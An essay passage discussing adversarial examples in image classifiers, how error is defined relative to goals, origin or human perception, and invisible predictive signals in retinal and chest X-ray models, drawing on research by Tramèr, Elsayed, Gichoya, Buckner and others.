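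Rubner's treatment of interests offers a solution, although he developed it for biology. He argues that a scientist may choose which capacity of a system to explain, but that this choice does not make the resulting claims about function a matter of opinion. Similarly, we could truthfully say that the filter is defective relative to the website's goal and helpful relative to the puppy sellers'. When the website's staff complain of a malfunction, their own goal is the relevant one. This makes the account consistent, but it means that "malfunction" always means "malfunction relative to someone's goal". If the website and the kitten seller disagree about whether to keep the weak signals, we can use the account to determine what the signals contribute to each one's goal, but not to decide whose goal should prevail.

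### The recommender that keeps people watching

A debate about trustworthy AI raises the same difficulty more sharply. Simion and Kelp hold that an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its functions. They base those functions on design and history, not on present contributions to goals. But their critics' main example is a problem for any theory on which a system's function can be good for some people and bad for others.

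Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, considers YouTube's recommender system, which its developers optimised to keep people watching and so earn advertising revenue. The system favours a video that would hold a person's attention better over one more similar to those they have already watched. Research has linked this to the disproportionate recommendation of conspiracy theories. If the system's function is to keep people watching, and it does that perfectly, Simion and Kelp's account seems to make it maximally trustworthy, a conclusion Carter considers untenable.

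They could avoid this by counting only representational functions, such as identifying a tumour or a face correctly. Carter objects that the account would then also deny trustworthiness to systems like AlphaCode, which writes computer programs and whose success depends on being useful rather than on representing something accurately. A classifier of cats and dogs would easily meet the restriction, but this would not settle the dispute over the advert filter, because the website and the kitten seller both want the filter to identify animals correctly and disagree about which errors matter more.

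Rune Nyrup raised a similar objection and proposed a different source for the obligations. As Kelp and Simion report his view, AI systems take over human-like roles in social practices, and their obligations come from the norms that should govern those practices. These are, roughly, the norms that would best help a practice achieve its overall social function. The advert filter does a job a human moderator might do. If the practice of moderating adverts exists to keep out banned sales without turning away honest sellers, the filter would be obliged to serve both aims, whatever its vendor or the website wanted.

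In their reply in the journal's 2025 volume, Kelp and Simion accept Carter's description of the recommender but deny that it refutes their account. That account concerns trustworthiness at a particular task, so the recommender may be entirely trustworthy at keeping people watching without being trustworthy at preventing the spread of conspiracy theories, which is not one of its functions. They compare it with a trustworthy gang member who promptly carries out a killing his boss ordered, and who is good at a role that nobody should have.

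Kelp and Simion argue against Nyrup that moving to social practices does not remove the problem. If the social function of the recommender's practice is to offer people things to watch, the system may serve that function perfectly and still spread conspiracy theories. Nyrup suggests that social practices might by definition benefit everyone or let people hold one another to account, but on that definition the recommender may not be taking part in a social practice. Kelp and Simion also reject the idea that machines become subject to moral norms when they take over human roles. Factory machines have replaced workers, and it would be strange to hold the machines to the workers' moral duties.

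The reply to Carter works well for malfunction. A recommender that holds people's attention with conspiracy theories has no fault that would stop it from doing what its owners want, so an engineer they hired would find nothing to repair. But on a goal-contribution account, viewers' goals count too. If the system regularly helps people find reliable information, that is one of its functions relative to them, and it may perform that function badly. Kelp and Simion deny that it has any such function, but their denial depends on deriving functions only from its design and history.

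Their reply to Nyrup is less complete, because they never quite explain why a machine in a human role could not inherit the job's practical standards without its moral ones. A filter that replaces a moderator could inherit the standard of catching banned adverts, just as a mechanical loom has to produce cloth that holds together.

They do agree with Nyrup that moral norms govern what people do with these systems, including whether to use them, how cautiously, and whether to modify them. On this view, the puppy adverts that get through are evidence that the filter is defective relative to the website's goal. If the website switches to a filter that relies on the ears alone and wrongly blocks one honest kitten advert in twenty, the kitten sellers may have a grievance against the website, even though the new filter does what the website needs.

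## Where human perception enters the judgement of error

The website in the last example counts an altered puppy advert as a miss because somebody is selling a puppy, whatever the photograph looks like. Researchers who measure errors on altered images rarely have a fact like that to check. Instead, they rely on human eyesight at three points before they call a changed label an error.

### Labels, budgets and inherited answers

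Human perception enters first through the labels, because people usually label training and test photographs by looking at them. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) makes this explicit by assuming a "labelling oracle", a function that gives every possible image its true label or marks it as having none. For handwritten digits, the oracle's label is what people would call the picture.

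How useful invisible signals are to a classifier depends partly on whether the labels record what people see or what was in front of the camera. In the two-signal example, the labels record the animal. The ears point to the wrong animal 5% of the time, so the weak signals can improve the classifier's predictions. If volunteers had labelled every input by its ears, the ears would always match the label and the best classifier would ignore the weak signals. Invisible signals can still help a real program predict labels that people gave by eye, because the program can only imperfectly work out from the pixels what those people saw.

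Human sight also enters through the perturbation budget, the limit on how much an input may be changed. On the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any input designed to make the classifier's answer differ from the oracle's. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this definition is hard to work with because it depends on the oracle, and consulting the oracle in practice means asking people about the altered images. Researchers therefore set a limit and assume that no change within it alters the true label.

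Finally, the altered image keeps the label of the original. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) count an altered image as misclassified if the classifier's answer differs from the label that people gave the unaltered one. They explicitly assume that the change is too small to affect the true class.

Some writers define adversarial attacks by reference to human judgement. The philosopher Buckner describes them as attacks that change the verdicts of machines but not of people. Elsayed and colleagues call this a common misunderstanding. They argue that an adversarial example is meant to cause a mistake, and that if it had to cause a departure from human judgement, none could fool a human. They give the example of deciding whether a number is prime, where we want the correct answer rather than people's hurried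 guess. But they concede that a mistake about a picture is harder to define, because an altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene.

### Why a fixed distance is a poor substitute for human similarity

Researchers limit the change to each pixel, the sum of the squared changes, or sometimes the number of pixels that may change. All three rules compare two pictures position by position, regardless of what the pictures show.

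Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with two altered copies of a photograph of a goldfinch. In one they replaced the bird with a pineapple, and in the other they spread random noise over the whole picture. Both copies are at a distance of 19 from the original by the sum-of-squares measure, but people notice the pineapple and not the noise. A classifier trained to keep its answer under every change of that size would have to label the pineapple *goldfinch*. If engineers train it to tolerate only smaller changes, they can no longer guarantee that it will ignore the noise. The same problem arises with any collection of photographs that contains small objects, because covering a small object changes few pixels.

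To solve this problem, a better distance would have to place every picture closer to all the pictures that people label the same way than to any picture they label differently. Anyone who had such a distance could label every picture correctly by keeping one example of each class and giving each new picture the label of the nearest example. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that finding the distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

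With an imperfect distance, any fixed budget will be too small for some changes or too large for others. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain picture into something else has size 5. If the budget is below 5, changes that exceed it can still fool the classifier, even when people would consider them irrelevant. A budget above 5 requires the classifier to keep its old answer for a picture that now shows something different.

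### Digits that change for people but not for the classifier

To test whether this happens in practice, Tramèr and colleagues looked for small changes to an image that alter what people see but not the classifier's answer. They call the changed images invariance adversarial examples. They used the MNIST digits because these were the only images for which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large changes.

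For each digit, their program slightly rotated, shifted and stretched training images of other digits, found the closest match, and changed the original to look more like it. Under the rule that counts changed pixels, it copied only the clusters of pixels that seemed necessary, typically about 25 pixels out of 784. Under the rule that limits the change to each pixel separately, it brought every pixel as close to its value in the match as the limit allowed. The researchers made 100 examples of each kind, and one researcher altered another 50 digits by hand.

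Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a digit other than the original.

| Alteration | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| A few pixels changed | 55% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by program | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by program | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

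These budgets are large. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.5 would be enough to turn any digit into a plain grey square.

The researchers next compared classifiers with the new human labels, using only the alterations that had succeeded. When a few pixels had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people on 80% of the digits, while five defended networks agreed on between 27% and 58%. For changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, the ordinary network agreed on 51% and the defended ones on between 8% and 27%. Some of the defences were not built for the kind of change tested, but the defences that were built for it also did badly.

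One defence was mathematically proven to give the original label to at least 87% of the test digits after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 digits that the program had altered by that much, it returned the original label for 96%. But its label matched what people now saw for only about 60% of them, and for only 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier will keep its answer, and for many of these digits people no longer thought that answer was right.

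Training against a larger budget made the disagreement worse. Even a network trained with a budget of 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more. So if we judge by what people see, training a classifier to resist small changes can cause new errors.

Such a classifier can still do well on ordinary tests because the digits in MNIST are so tidy. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. In MNIST, this number is a fairly good guide to whether a digit is an 8, and it withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it is presumably a poor guide for handwriting in general. Like the wolf detector that relied on snow, such a classifier errs by using a signal that is both visible and robust. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training set reduced the problem, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

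The evidence is thinner for colour photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16 brightness steps out of 255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and other work in which a change of 25 steps reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 photographs. The change to the photograph of the shelter's tabby is far smaller, so it is unlikely to have turned the cat into something else.

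### How invisible the signals are

So far we have assumed that people can't see what the classifier responds to. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested a version of this assumption. In seven of their eight experiments, they told people that a machine had labelled some odd pictures and asked them to guess its labels. The pictures included abstract patterns that a network had labelled as everyday objects, altered digits, and photographs with a patch of noise in one corner. When people chose between the machine's label for an abstract pattern and a random label, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. When they chose among 48 labels, 88% of people matched the machine more often than chance would predict.

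The second figure is much less impressive than it looks. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that a person could beat chance by matching the machine on two pictures out of 48. By that measure, about 45% of a blindfolded group would appear to agree with the machine. On average, people matched the machine on about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% for guessing. For the altered digits, the average was 16%, compared with 11% for guessing.

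Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using superficial clues to rule out labels. For example, the machine labelled a bright orange curve *volcano*, which is easy to guess when the alternatives are random. When the researchers offered *lighter*, *missile* and *table lamp* instead, and chose similarly tempting alternatives for nine other patterns, people's agreement with the machine fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%. Agreement was no better than chance for patterns the researchers had generated themselves, which resembled television static.

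Most of these pictures contain patterns that anyone can see, unlike the altered tabby. The altered panda that a classifier labelled a gibbon is more like the tabby, and Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could find a gibbon in it. Such changes are often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. Zhou and Firestone suggest that we may miss them because of the limits of our eyes, not because we have a different idea of what a gibbon looks like. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight cannot be the main difference between people and machines, since changes of colour or pose that everyone notices also fool classifiers. Both points could be true, but of different attacks.

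Elsayed and colleagues tried to fool people with alterations to ordinary photographs. They showed 38 people pictures of cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of random patterns. The alterations, of 32 brightness steps out of 255, were noticeable but too small to mislead anyone with time to look. The researchers designed the alterations to fool ten networks at once, each with a first layer that imitated the eye's blurring, to make them more likely to work on people. As a control, they turned some alterations upside down before adding them to the photographs.

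People made more mistakes with the altered photographs. Of the 35 who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate than with unaltered photographs, and 22 were less accurate than with the alterations turned upside down. In another test, both available answers were wrong. For example, someone choosing between *cat* and *dog* might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards *dog*. People picked the intended answer more often than chance. This result is more informative, because an alteration that only degraded the picture would not lead people to choose one wrong answer over the other.

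Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used alterations of between 2 and 16 steps. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, for example an omelette altered towards *cat* in one version and towards *truck* in the other. The researchers asked them which version looked more like a cat. At 2 steps, people chose the version that the networks would favour on 52% of trials (chance is 50%), and a network that had played no part in making the alterations chose it on 85.3%. When asked about trucks instead, people shifted towards the other version, so they were not just picking the clearer picture.

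An effect of two percentage points is small, but with this many people it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it grew with the size of the change. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. Some of what people responded to may have been more familiar, such as the edges of objects. In a separate experiment, people preferred alterations made with one type of network, whose changes tended to follow object edges, and the preference was slightly stronger where the edges were stronger.

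These alterations therefore have some effect on human vision, but for the shelter's purposes they are still invisible. People who labelled single altered photographs in the 2023 study made few mistakes even at 16 steps, and an influence that shows up in two choices out of a hundred would not help a volunteer tell an altered tabby from an unaltered one. The studies also do not establish that people respond to non-robust features that predict the correct label. Showing that would take a retraining experiment like the one with mislabelled photographs.

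### The right answer by origin and by appearance

Elsayed and colleagues ask whether their altered pictures fooled people or had become pictures of something else. They answer that people with unlimited time still gave the original labels, but add that anyone who wants to fool people with unlimited time will need a better guide to the truth than human labelling. They also show a photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. An alteration of only 8 steps made it look more like a dog, even on a long look. If a stronger alteration convinced everybody, we would have to say either that everybody was wrong about a cat or that the picture had become a picture of a dog.

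A classifier's answer can be judged against the image's origin or its appearance. If origin is the standard, a photograph of a dog remains a photograph of a dog however its pixels are changed. The right answer under the appearance standard is whatever people would call the image as it is now. Researchers can usually leave the choice open because both standards give the same answer when an alteration is faint. But Tramèr and colleagues altered a 3 until people read it as a 5, so the right answer for that image is 3 by origin and 5 by appearance.

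| Altered image | Right by origin | Right by appearance | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shelter's tabby | Cat | Cat | Dog |
| A 3 that people now read as a 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Judged by the original digits, the classifier with the mathematical proof scored 96% on the images that the program altered, and most of its supposed errors were correct answers. The better standard depends on what the digits are for. If someone has turned a 3 into an 8 on a cheque, the bank wants to know the amount that the customer wrote. But if a council repaints the number on a house, the person delivering a parcel needs the new number.

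In the two-signal example, the label is the animal that produced the ears and the weak signals, so an attacker who shifts the signals does not change the label. We could instead score the same classifiers by whether they agree with people who see only the ears. On ordinary inputs, the best combination agrees with people when the ears are accurate and it names the right animal, or when the ears mislead both. That happens 0.95 × 0.997 + 0.05 × 0.103 = 95.2% of the time. If the attack still pushes the weak signals away from the real animal, agreement falls to 0.95 × 0.103 + 0.05 × 0.997 = 14.8%.

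| Classifier and standard | Ordinary inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best combination, by origin | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| Best combination, by appearance | 95.2% | 14.8% |
| Ears only, by origin | 95% | 95% |
| Ears only, by appearance | 100% | 100% |

Under attack, the best combination does badly by either standard, but on ordinary inputs the two standards rank the classifiers in opposite orders. When a cat's ears look like a dog's and the weak signals lead the classifier to answer *cat*, the answer is correct by origin but wrong by appearance. Anyone who uses the appearance standard to explain the error on the altered tabby will therefore also have to count some correct identifications of ordinary inputs as errors.

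If a photograph's correct label depends on which animal was photographed, the classifier's answer in the perturbed case is an error regardless of what humans can see. The shelter could take its labels from microchip records, which list each animal's species, and keep the label *cat* for the altered photograph because the animal is still a cat. A clerk who had seen neither photograph could use the records to mark the answer *dog* as wrong. On this standard, the volunteers' labels are evidence about the animal, and a vet could correct them.

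Even if error is judged by what a photograph originally showed, the test needs a budget to be fair. A photograph of a tabby painted entirely grey still began as a photograph of a tabby, so *dog* would be an error, but no classifier could do better than guess. The budget can keep the test fair without reference to what people notice, so long as it leaves some evidence of the animal. In the two-signal example, an attacker who could shift every input by 1 could set the ears to zero for all the animals and cancel the average difference in the weak signals, making cats and dogs exactly alike.

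### Where origin gives out

A drawing of a cat need not come from any particular cat. We might say that its origin is the intention of the person who drew it, so a child's drawing of a dog would be a drawing of a dog even if every adult took it for a cat. We could then call it an error when a faint alteration to a scanned drawing changes the classifier's label. But intention can't settle the label of a doodle made without a plan, or of a picture that a program generated at random. For those, what people see in the picture may be the only basis for a label.

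Heavily edited photographs are hard to label for another reason. The goldfinch picture began as a photograph of a goldfinch, but the editing removed the goldfinch, so it would be unreasonable to keep the old label. We could trace each part of the picture separately and say that the middle comes from a photograph of a pineapple. This works for a pasted object, but it works less well if someone changes a tabby into a spaniel a few pixels at a time, because every stage has the same origin and at some point the picture stops showing a cat. To decide where that point is, we have to ask either how much information about the tabby is left or what people would call the picture. The answers can differ, because a program might recover the tabby from traces that nobody can see.

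Some categories are defined by how things look to people. Suppose the shelter's website lets visitors search for cats that look friendly. A cat looks friendly if people think it does, regardless of what its microchip or temper shows. If an alteration that nobody notices makes the classifier withdraw the label, the classifier is wrong because people's reactions have not changed. Human sight is part of the standard here because of what "looks friendly" means, which does not imply that it is part of the standard for *cat*.

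Even for such categories, "what people would call it" needs to be more exact. People often took one of Elsayed and colleagues' altered spiders for a snake when they saw it only for an instant, but not when they had time to look, so the standard has to specify how long they may look. Zhou and Firestone also distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and people can say which of two omelettes looks more like a cat although neither looks to be a cat. If the website asked only whether a cat looks friendly, an alteration of two brightness steps would almost never change the right answer. If it ranked two nearly identical photographs by how many people find each one friendly, the same alteration might change the right answer without any visitor being able to say why.

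## Whether a signal is suspect because humans cannot see it

Which cats look friendly depends on people's reactions, but which animals are cats does not. Even so, someone who learns that the shelter's program recognises cats by a faint pattern may feel that its correct labels don't really count as successes. A defender of the program could answer that this feeling depends on the human-perception standard:

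1. The program meets its stated aim, which is to label ordinary photographs correctly.
2. Its signals are real, because they predict the correct label in photographs that its makers kept out of training.
3. These signals differ from the ones people approve of, such as ears and whiskers, only in being invisible to people.
4. Therefore, anyone who calls the program's success a failure assumes that it ought to see as people do.

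The argument applies to the natural case but not to the altered tabby, where the label is wrong. Its conclusion is hard to reject if invisibility is the only difference, but that is doubtful.

### In what sense the vulnerability is human

Ilyas and colleagues come close to this argument when they call adversarial vulnerability a "human-centric phenomenon". They add that the features are non-robust only under a notion of similarity that humans chose.

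A simplified model in the same paper treats each class of pictures as a cloud of points, with both clouds the same shape. Suppose that brightness typically varies by 10 units between pictures and a faint texture by 0.1. An attacker who may change either one by 0.5 can shift brightness by a twentieth of its ordinary variation and texture by five times its ordinary variation, so the texture is much more fragile. If the limit on changes were set relative to ordinary variation instead, the two would be equally fragile. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total amount of variation, the attacker in their model does the least damage when the clouds are equally wide in every direction.

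So people do choose how to measure a small change, but ordinary training does not depend on that choice, and a program that uses a fragile feature has not departed from its training. Still, an objection to fragility need not be an objection to the program using features that humans cannot see. The puppy sellers on the advert website keep their alterations small because buyers still have to see a puppy. Buyers' eyesight therefore limits the alterations the filter has to handle, and the website's owners can want a filter that works despite those alterations without wanting it to rely on the same features as buyers do.

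An accurate classifier does not always have to be fragile, either. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset for which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training produces one that is accurate but fragile. Someone who objects to the fragile classifier can therefore point to a better one.

### Complaints that do not depend on human eyes

An invisible signal may be easier to manipulate than a visible one. In the two-signal example, an attacker can bring a typical cat's average weak signal to zero by shifting each input by 0.02. Bringing the ear signal to zero takes a shift of 1, fifty times as large. A buyer could object to how easily the weak signal can be manipulated without knowing which signal humans can see.

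The signal may also be less stable, like the trace that one volunteer's phone left in the shelter's cat photographs, or it may be harder to check. A volunteer can look at a cat's ears to see whether they support the program's answer, but she cannot do that with the faint pattern.

None of these faults follows from invisibility. Shops trust the ultraviolet marks on banknotes, which are invisible without a special lamp, because the marks are hard to forge and the lamp is cheap. A price sticker is visible, but anyone can swap it for another. Whether an invisible signal has any of these faults therefore depends on the signal, and researchers have studied two examples closely in medical images.

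### Sex in photographs of the retina

Eye specialists have examined the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, since the mid-1800s but have not learned to tell a man's from a woman's. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that can. Clinicians trained it with a commercial tool that requires no programming, on about 174,000 photographs of 84,743 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study.

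Such a model is usually scored by the area under the curve, or AUC, which here is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen woman's retina as more likely to be female than a randomly chosen man's. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The clinicians' model scored 0.93, and they report that an earlier model, which engineers had trained on ten times as many photographs, scored 0.97.

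The model was right about 86.5% of the UK Biobank test photographs but only 78.6% of 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital. Many of the Moorfields patients had damage at the fovea, the centre of the retina. The model was right about 69.4% of the photographs with such damage and 85.4% of those without it. The overall drop looks like the instability that critics worry about, but the model remained almost as accurate in a different hospital with a different camera when disease had not disturbed the fovea, which seems to carry much of the signal.

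The researchers also tested the model on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to read, and it classified 77.0% of them correctly. In one test photograph, the patient's recorded sex differed from the genetic sex. The model predicted the genetic sex, so its answer counted as an error. A single photograph proves little about the model, but it shows that a database label can itself be disputed.

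Ophthalmologists later learned to see the signal. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a network to look for retinal features that differ by sex, then taught those features to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, or than a group of 31 non-experts, at identifying sex from retinal images. Afterwards their performance rose by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect.

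People can also measure some of what the networks respond to. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports that the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it together predict a young adult's sex with an AUC of 0.78. This is well below 0.97, and in March 2026 *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still described the specific features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

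A 2025 follow-up, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, used this ability to study whether diabetic eye disease looks different in men and women. According to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes related blindness risk prevention*, the researchers used 2,967 photographs and matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood sugar, so that the network could not infer sex from those differences.

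### Race in chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The researchers treat race as a social category, not a biological one. Radiologists generally believe that nobody can identify race from an X-ray. Networks trained on any of three large collections of chest X-rays scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection. On a collection from elsewhere, they scored between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the collection and the racial group.

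They then looked for an ordinary explanation. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body-mass index together at most 0.65. But a network scored only 0.75 after training on data with an equal distribution of diseases, so disease may contribute more than the result for diagnoses alone suggests.

The signal was hard to remove. When the researchers filtered out the coarse structure of the pictures, the radiologists among them could not tell that they were looking at X-rays, but the networks still did well. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Even when the pictures were shrunk to 4 × 4 pixels, the networks did better than chance. A signal that people cannot see can therefore still survive heavy damage. An adversary might still be able to reverse this one with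 a tiny change, because an attack is different from random damage.

Gichoya and colleagues call the finding "an enormous risk for all model deployments in medical imaging". They had in mind the earlier evidence of harm in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, which is about models that wrongly report a patient as healthy. They say that such models would do this more often to Black and female patients than to white and male ones. A diagnostic model that can recognise race might use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues also say that models appear to use this ability, but their experiments tested only whether networks can recognise race.

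In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained a network to diagnose diseases, froze its weights, and then trained a small classifier to predict race from the network's internal state. The classifier scored 0.639 for patients from the same hospital, far below the scores of networks trained to find race. The comparison is rough because the test patients differed, but a network trained for diagnosis seems to keep little of the information about race that the picture contains. They also cite earlier work in which diagnostic networks held about as much of this information as a network trained only on everyday photographs.

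They also tried to remove the signal by cropping each X-ray to a box around the lungs or masking everything outside the lungs. The table gives AUCs for patients from another hospital.

| Preparation of the X-ray | Predicting race | Diagnosing disease |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Masked outside the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping removed some of the signal for patients from the other hospital, with almost no loss in diagnostic performance, but not for patients from the original hospital. The evidence that it made diagnosis fairer is weak. The average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups narrowed from 0.078 to 0.068 at the other hospital but widened from 0.033 to 0.035 at the original one.

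Researchers still disagree about where the signal comes from. Gichoya and colleagues found that it persisted when all the images came from one hospital and one type of equipment. *RadDiff* (2026), which looks for differences between sets of X-rays and describes them in words, attributes race prediction largely to non-biological factors, such as how staff took the images. If that is right, the signal has something in common with the trace from the volunteer's phone, although it carries over to other hospitals much better than such a trace would.

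*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which examined 117 chest X-ray models, provides the most direct evidence on harm. At one of the hospitals, none of the models had a significant race difference in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients. But in 107 of them, the false positive rate, which is how often a model answers yes when the correct answer is no, differed significantly by race. A model can rank patients equally well within each group and still produce more false positives in one group if it applies the same cut-off to everyone. The researchers could measure this from patients' records without identifying the signals that the models use.

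### Why one was a discovery and the other a hazard

Specialists could not see either signal, and both carried over to other hospitals. Neither prediction is of much direct use to a doctor, since a patient's sex and recorded race are usually on the chart. Yet Korot and colleagues present predicting sex as a step towards finding new signs of disease, and VCHRI's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), a research institute's account of Delavari and colleagues' work, describes identifying "previously unseen characteristics" of various conditions. If invisibility to people made a signal suspect, the two signals should have had the same reception.

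The difference lies in the consequences people expected. A physical difference between men's and women's eyes might help researchers understand eye disease. But race is a social category with a long history of unequal treatment in medicine, and researchers had already reported unequal errors in chest X-ray models. Radiologists had also assumed that their images carried no information about race, so few people would have thought to check whether a model was using it.

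The same attribute can be a discovery in one use and a hazard in another. Knopp, Bender and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*, treat sex as a hazard in photoacoustic tomography, a type of scan that combines light and sound. Gichoya and colleagues mention that predicting sex from retinal photographs might bias a model's results. In the study of 117 chest X-ray models, most models' false-positive rates differed by sex as well as by race.

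A hospital could object to a diagnostic model that uses race even if every radiologist could see race in an X-ray. The objection might even be stronger, since radiologists could then make the same mistake. Staff are less likely to notice the problem when they cannot see the signal, which is a reason to test the model's errors group by group.

### Neither signal nor noise

The defender also assumes that a signal is real if it predicts the label. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that a predictive pattern may instead be a processing artefact, a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world. A lens flare in a photograph, for example, indicates where the light came from, but nothing in the scene looks like the flare.

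Buckner's clearest example is the Doppler effect. Suppose a train sounds a horn at 400 hertz as it approaches at 34 metres per second, a tenth of the speed of sound. Someone on the platform hears

400 · 340 / (340 − 34) = 444 hertz,

and about 364 hertz once the train has passed. A listener who didn't know about the effect might conclude that the horn itself had changed. But one who knows the formula can use the pitch to work out the train's speed, and weather forecasters use Doppler shifts in much the same way. There could be a perturbed case here too. If a prankster in a parked van plays a horn at 444 hertz, a meter that relies on pitch will report a train moving at 34 metres per second.

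His other main example comes from mathematics. A square wave, which jumps back and forth between −1 and 1, is the sum of infinitely many smooth waves:

(4/π) · (sin x + sin 3x / 3 + sin 5x / 5 + …).

The sum of any finite number of these waves overshoots near the jump. With five waves, it peaks at 1.18 instead of 1, and with 125 waves the peak is just as high but 25 times closer to the jump. This overshoot, called the Gibbs phenomenon, is a good guide to where the jump is but not to the height of the wave.

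Whether the overshoot counts as an error depends on what someone wants to know. Buckner imagines an analyst who applies this mathematics to heartbeat recordings. If she wants to measure the rhythm, the overshoot may help by making the different parts of each beat stand out. If she is measuring voltage to set a pacemaker, the overshoot could lead to a serious mistake.

This weakens the claim that the signals the shelter's program uses are real. The experiment with mislabelled photographs showed that the invisible patterns were not just noise. But artefacts can be predictive too, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the patterns are artefacts or properties of cats. The difference may not matter to the shelter while the program is labelling ordinary photographs, but it matters when someone changes the network's design or the software that prepares the photographs, because a pattern that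 depends on the processing may then disappear.

Buckner suggests ways to find out whether a pattern is an artefact of the method that detects it. One is to analyse the same data by many different methods and see whether the pattern keeps appearing. Li and colleagues did something similar when they found that adversarial examples made for one training method rarely fooled networks trained by another, which is some evidence that the patterns depend on the method. Another is to intervene on the pattern and see whether the thing it predicts changes. For example, a forest on Buckner's cycling route used to give him migraines with a spreading blind spot. The blind spot was a perfect sign that he was in that forest in sunshine, but treating the migraine would not have changed the trees.

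He also warns against dismissing a pattern just because people can't perceive it. Many animals have four types of colour receptor, while most people have three, so plumage that looks dull to us may have a bright pattern that birds can see.

Buckner sometimes uses "non-robust" to mean that humans cannot grasp a feature, but it is better to distinguish the two properties. The radiologists could not see the race signal in X-rays, yet it remained detectable in heavily degraded images. The ophthalmologists learned to recognise retinal features they previously could not see.

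### Why some properties seem natural

Our preference for ears over faint patterns may itself need justification. In the mid-twentieth century, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain future time or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. So why do these emeralds support the claim that emeralds are green, but not the claim that they are grue?

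"Grue" seems artificial to us because we define it using a date. But someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue before that date or green after it) could define "green" as grue before the date and bleen afterwards, and to that person "green" would seem artificial. Goodman concluded that we prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in our practice.

Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features raises the same problem. The robust feature and its fragile counterpart agree on every real picture, so we cannot use the pictures to determine which to rely on, just as we cannot use the emeralds examined so far to choose between "green" and "grue". Buckner makes a similar comparison with Goh's mixture of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. He regards such mixtures as unwanted artefacts because a better feature could always replace them. Sums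 of many weak patterns, like those in the two-signal example, might be worth keeping, however.

W. V. Quine answered Goodman by appealing to evolution. Some properties strike us as natural because noticing them helped our ancestors survive, and this gives us some reason to trust them. It is also the best available reason to give a visible signal more initial trust than an invisible one. But that trust rests on a track record, and a faint pattern can acquire one too, by predicting labels in photographs from many places over many years. Quine expected mature sciences to gradually give up our inborn sense of similarity as they found properties that worked better. Buckner takes this to mean that properties only machines can detect might turn out to be good ones for science. He suggests protein folding as a possible example, though he admits that this is speculation.

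### When a human standard is reasonable

A classifier that relies on signals that people cannot see is unfit for its job when that job is to judge or report what people see. Suppose a council uses a program to find road signs that have faded too much for drivers to read. If the program reads a faded sign from traces that no driver could make out, and so passes it as legible, it has failed at its task even though it read the sign correctly. Similarly, a program that describes photographs to blind users may be supposed to report what a sighted friend would notice.

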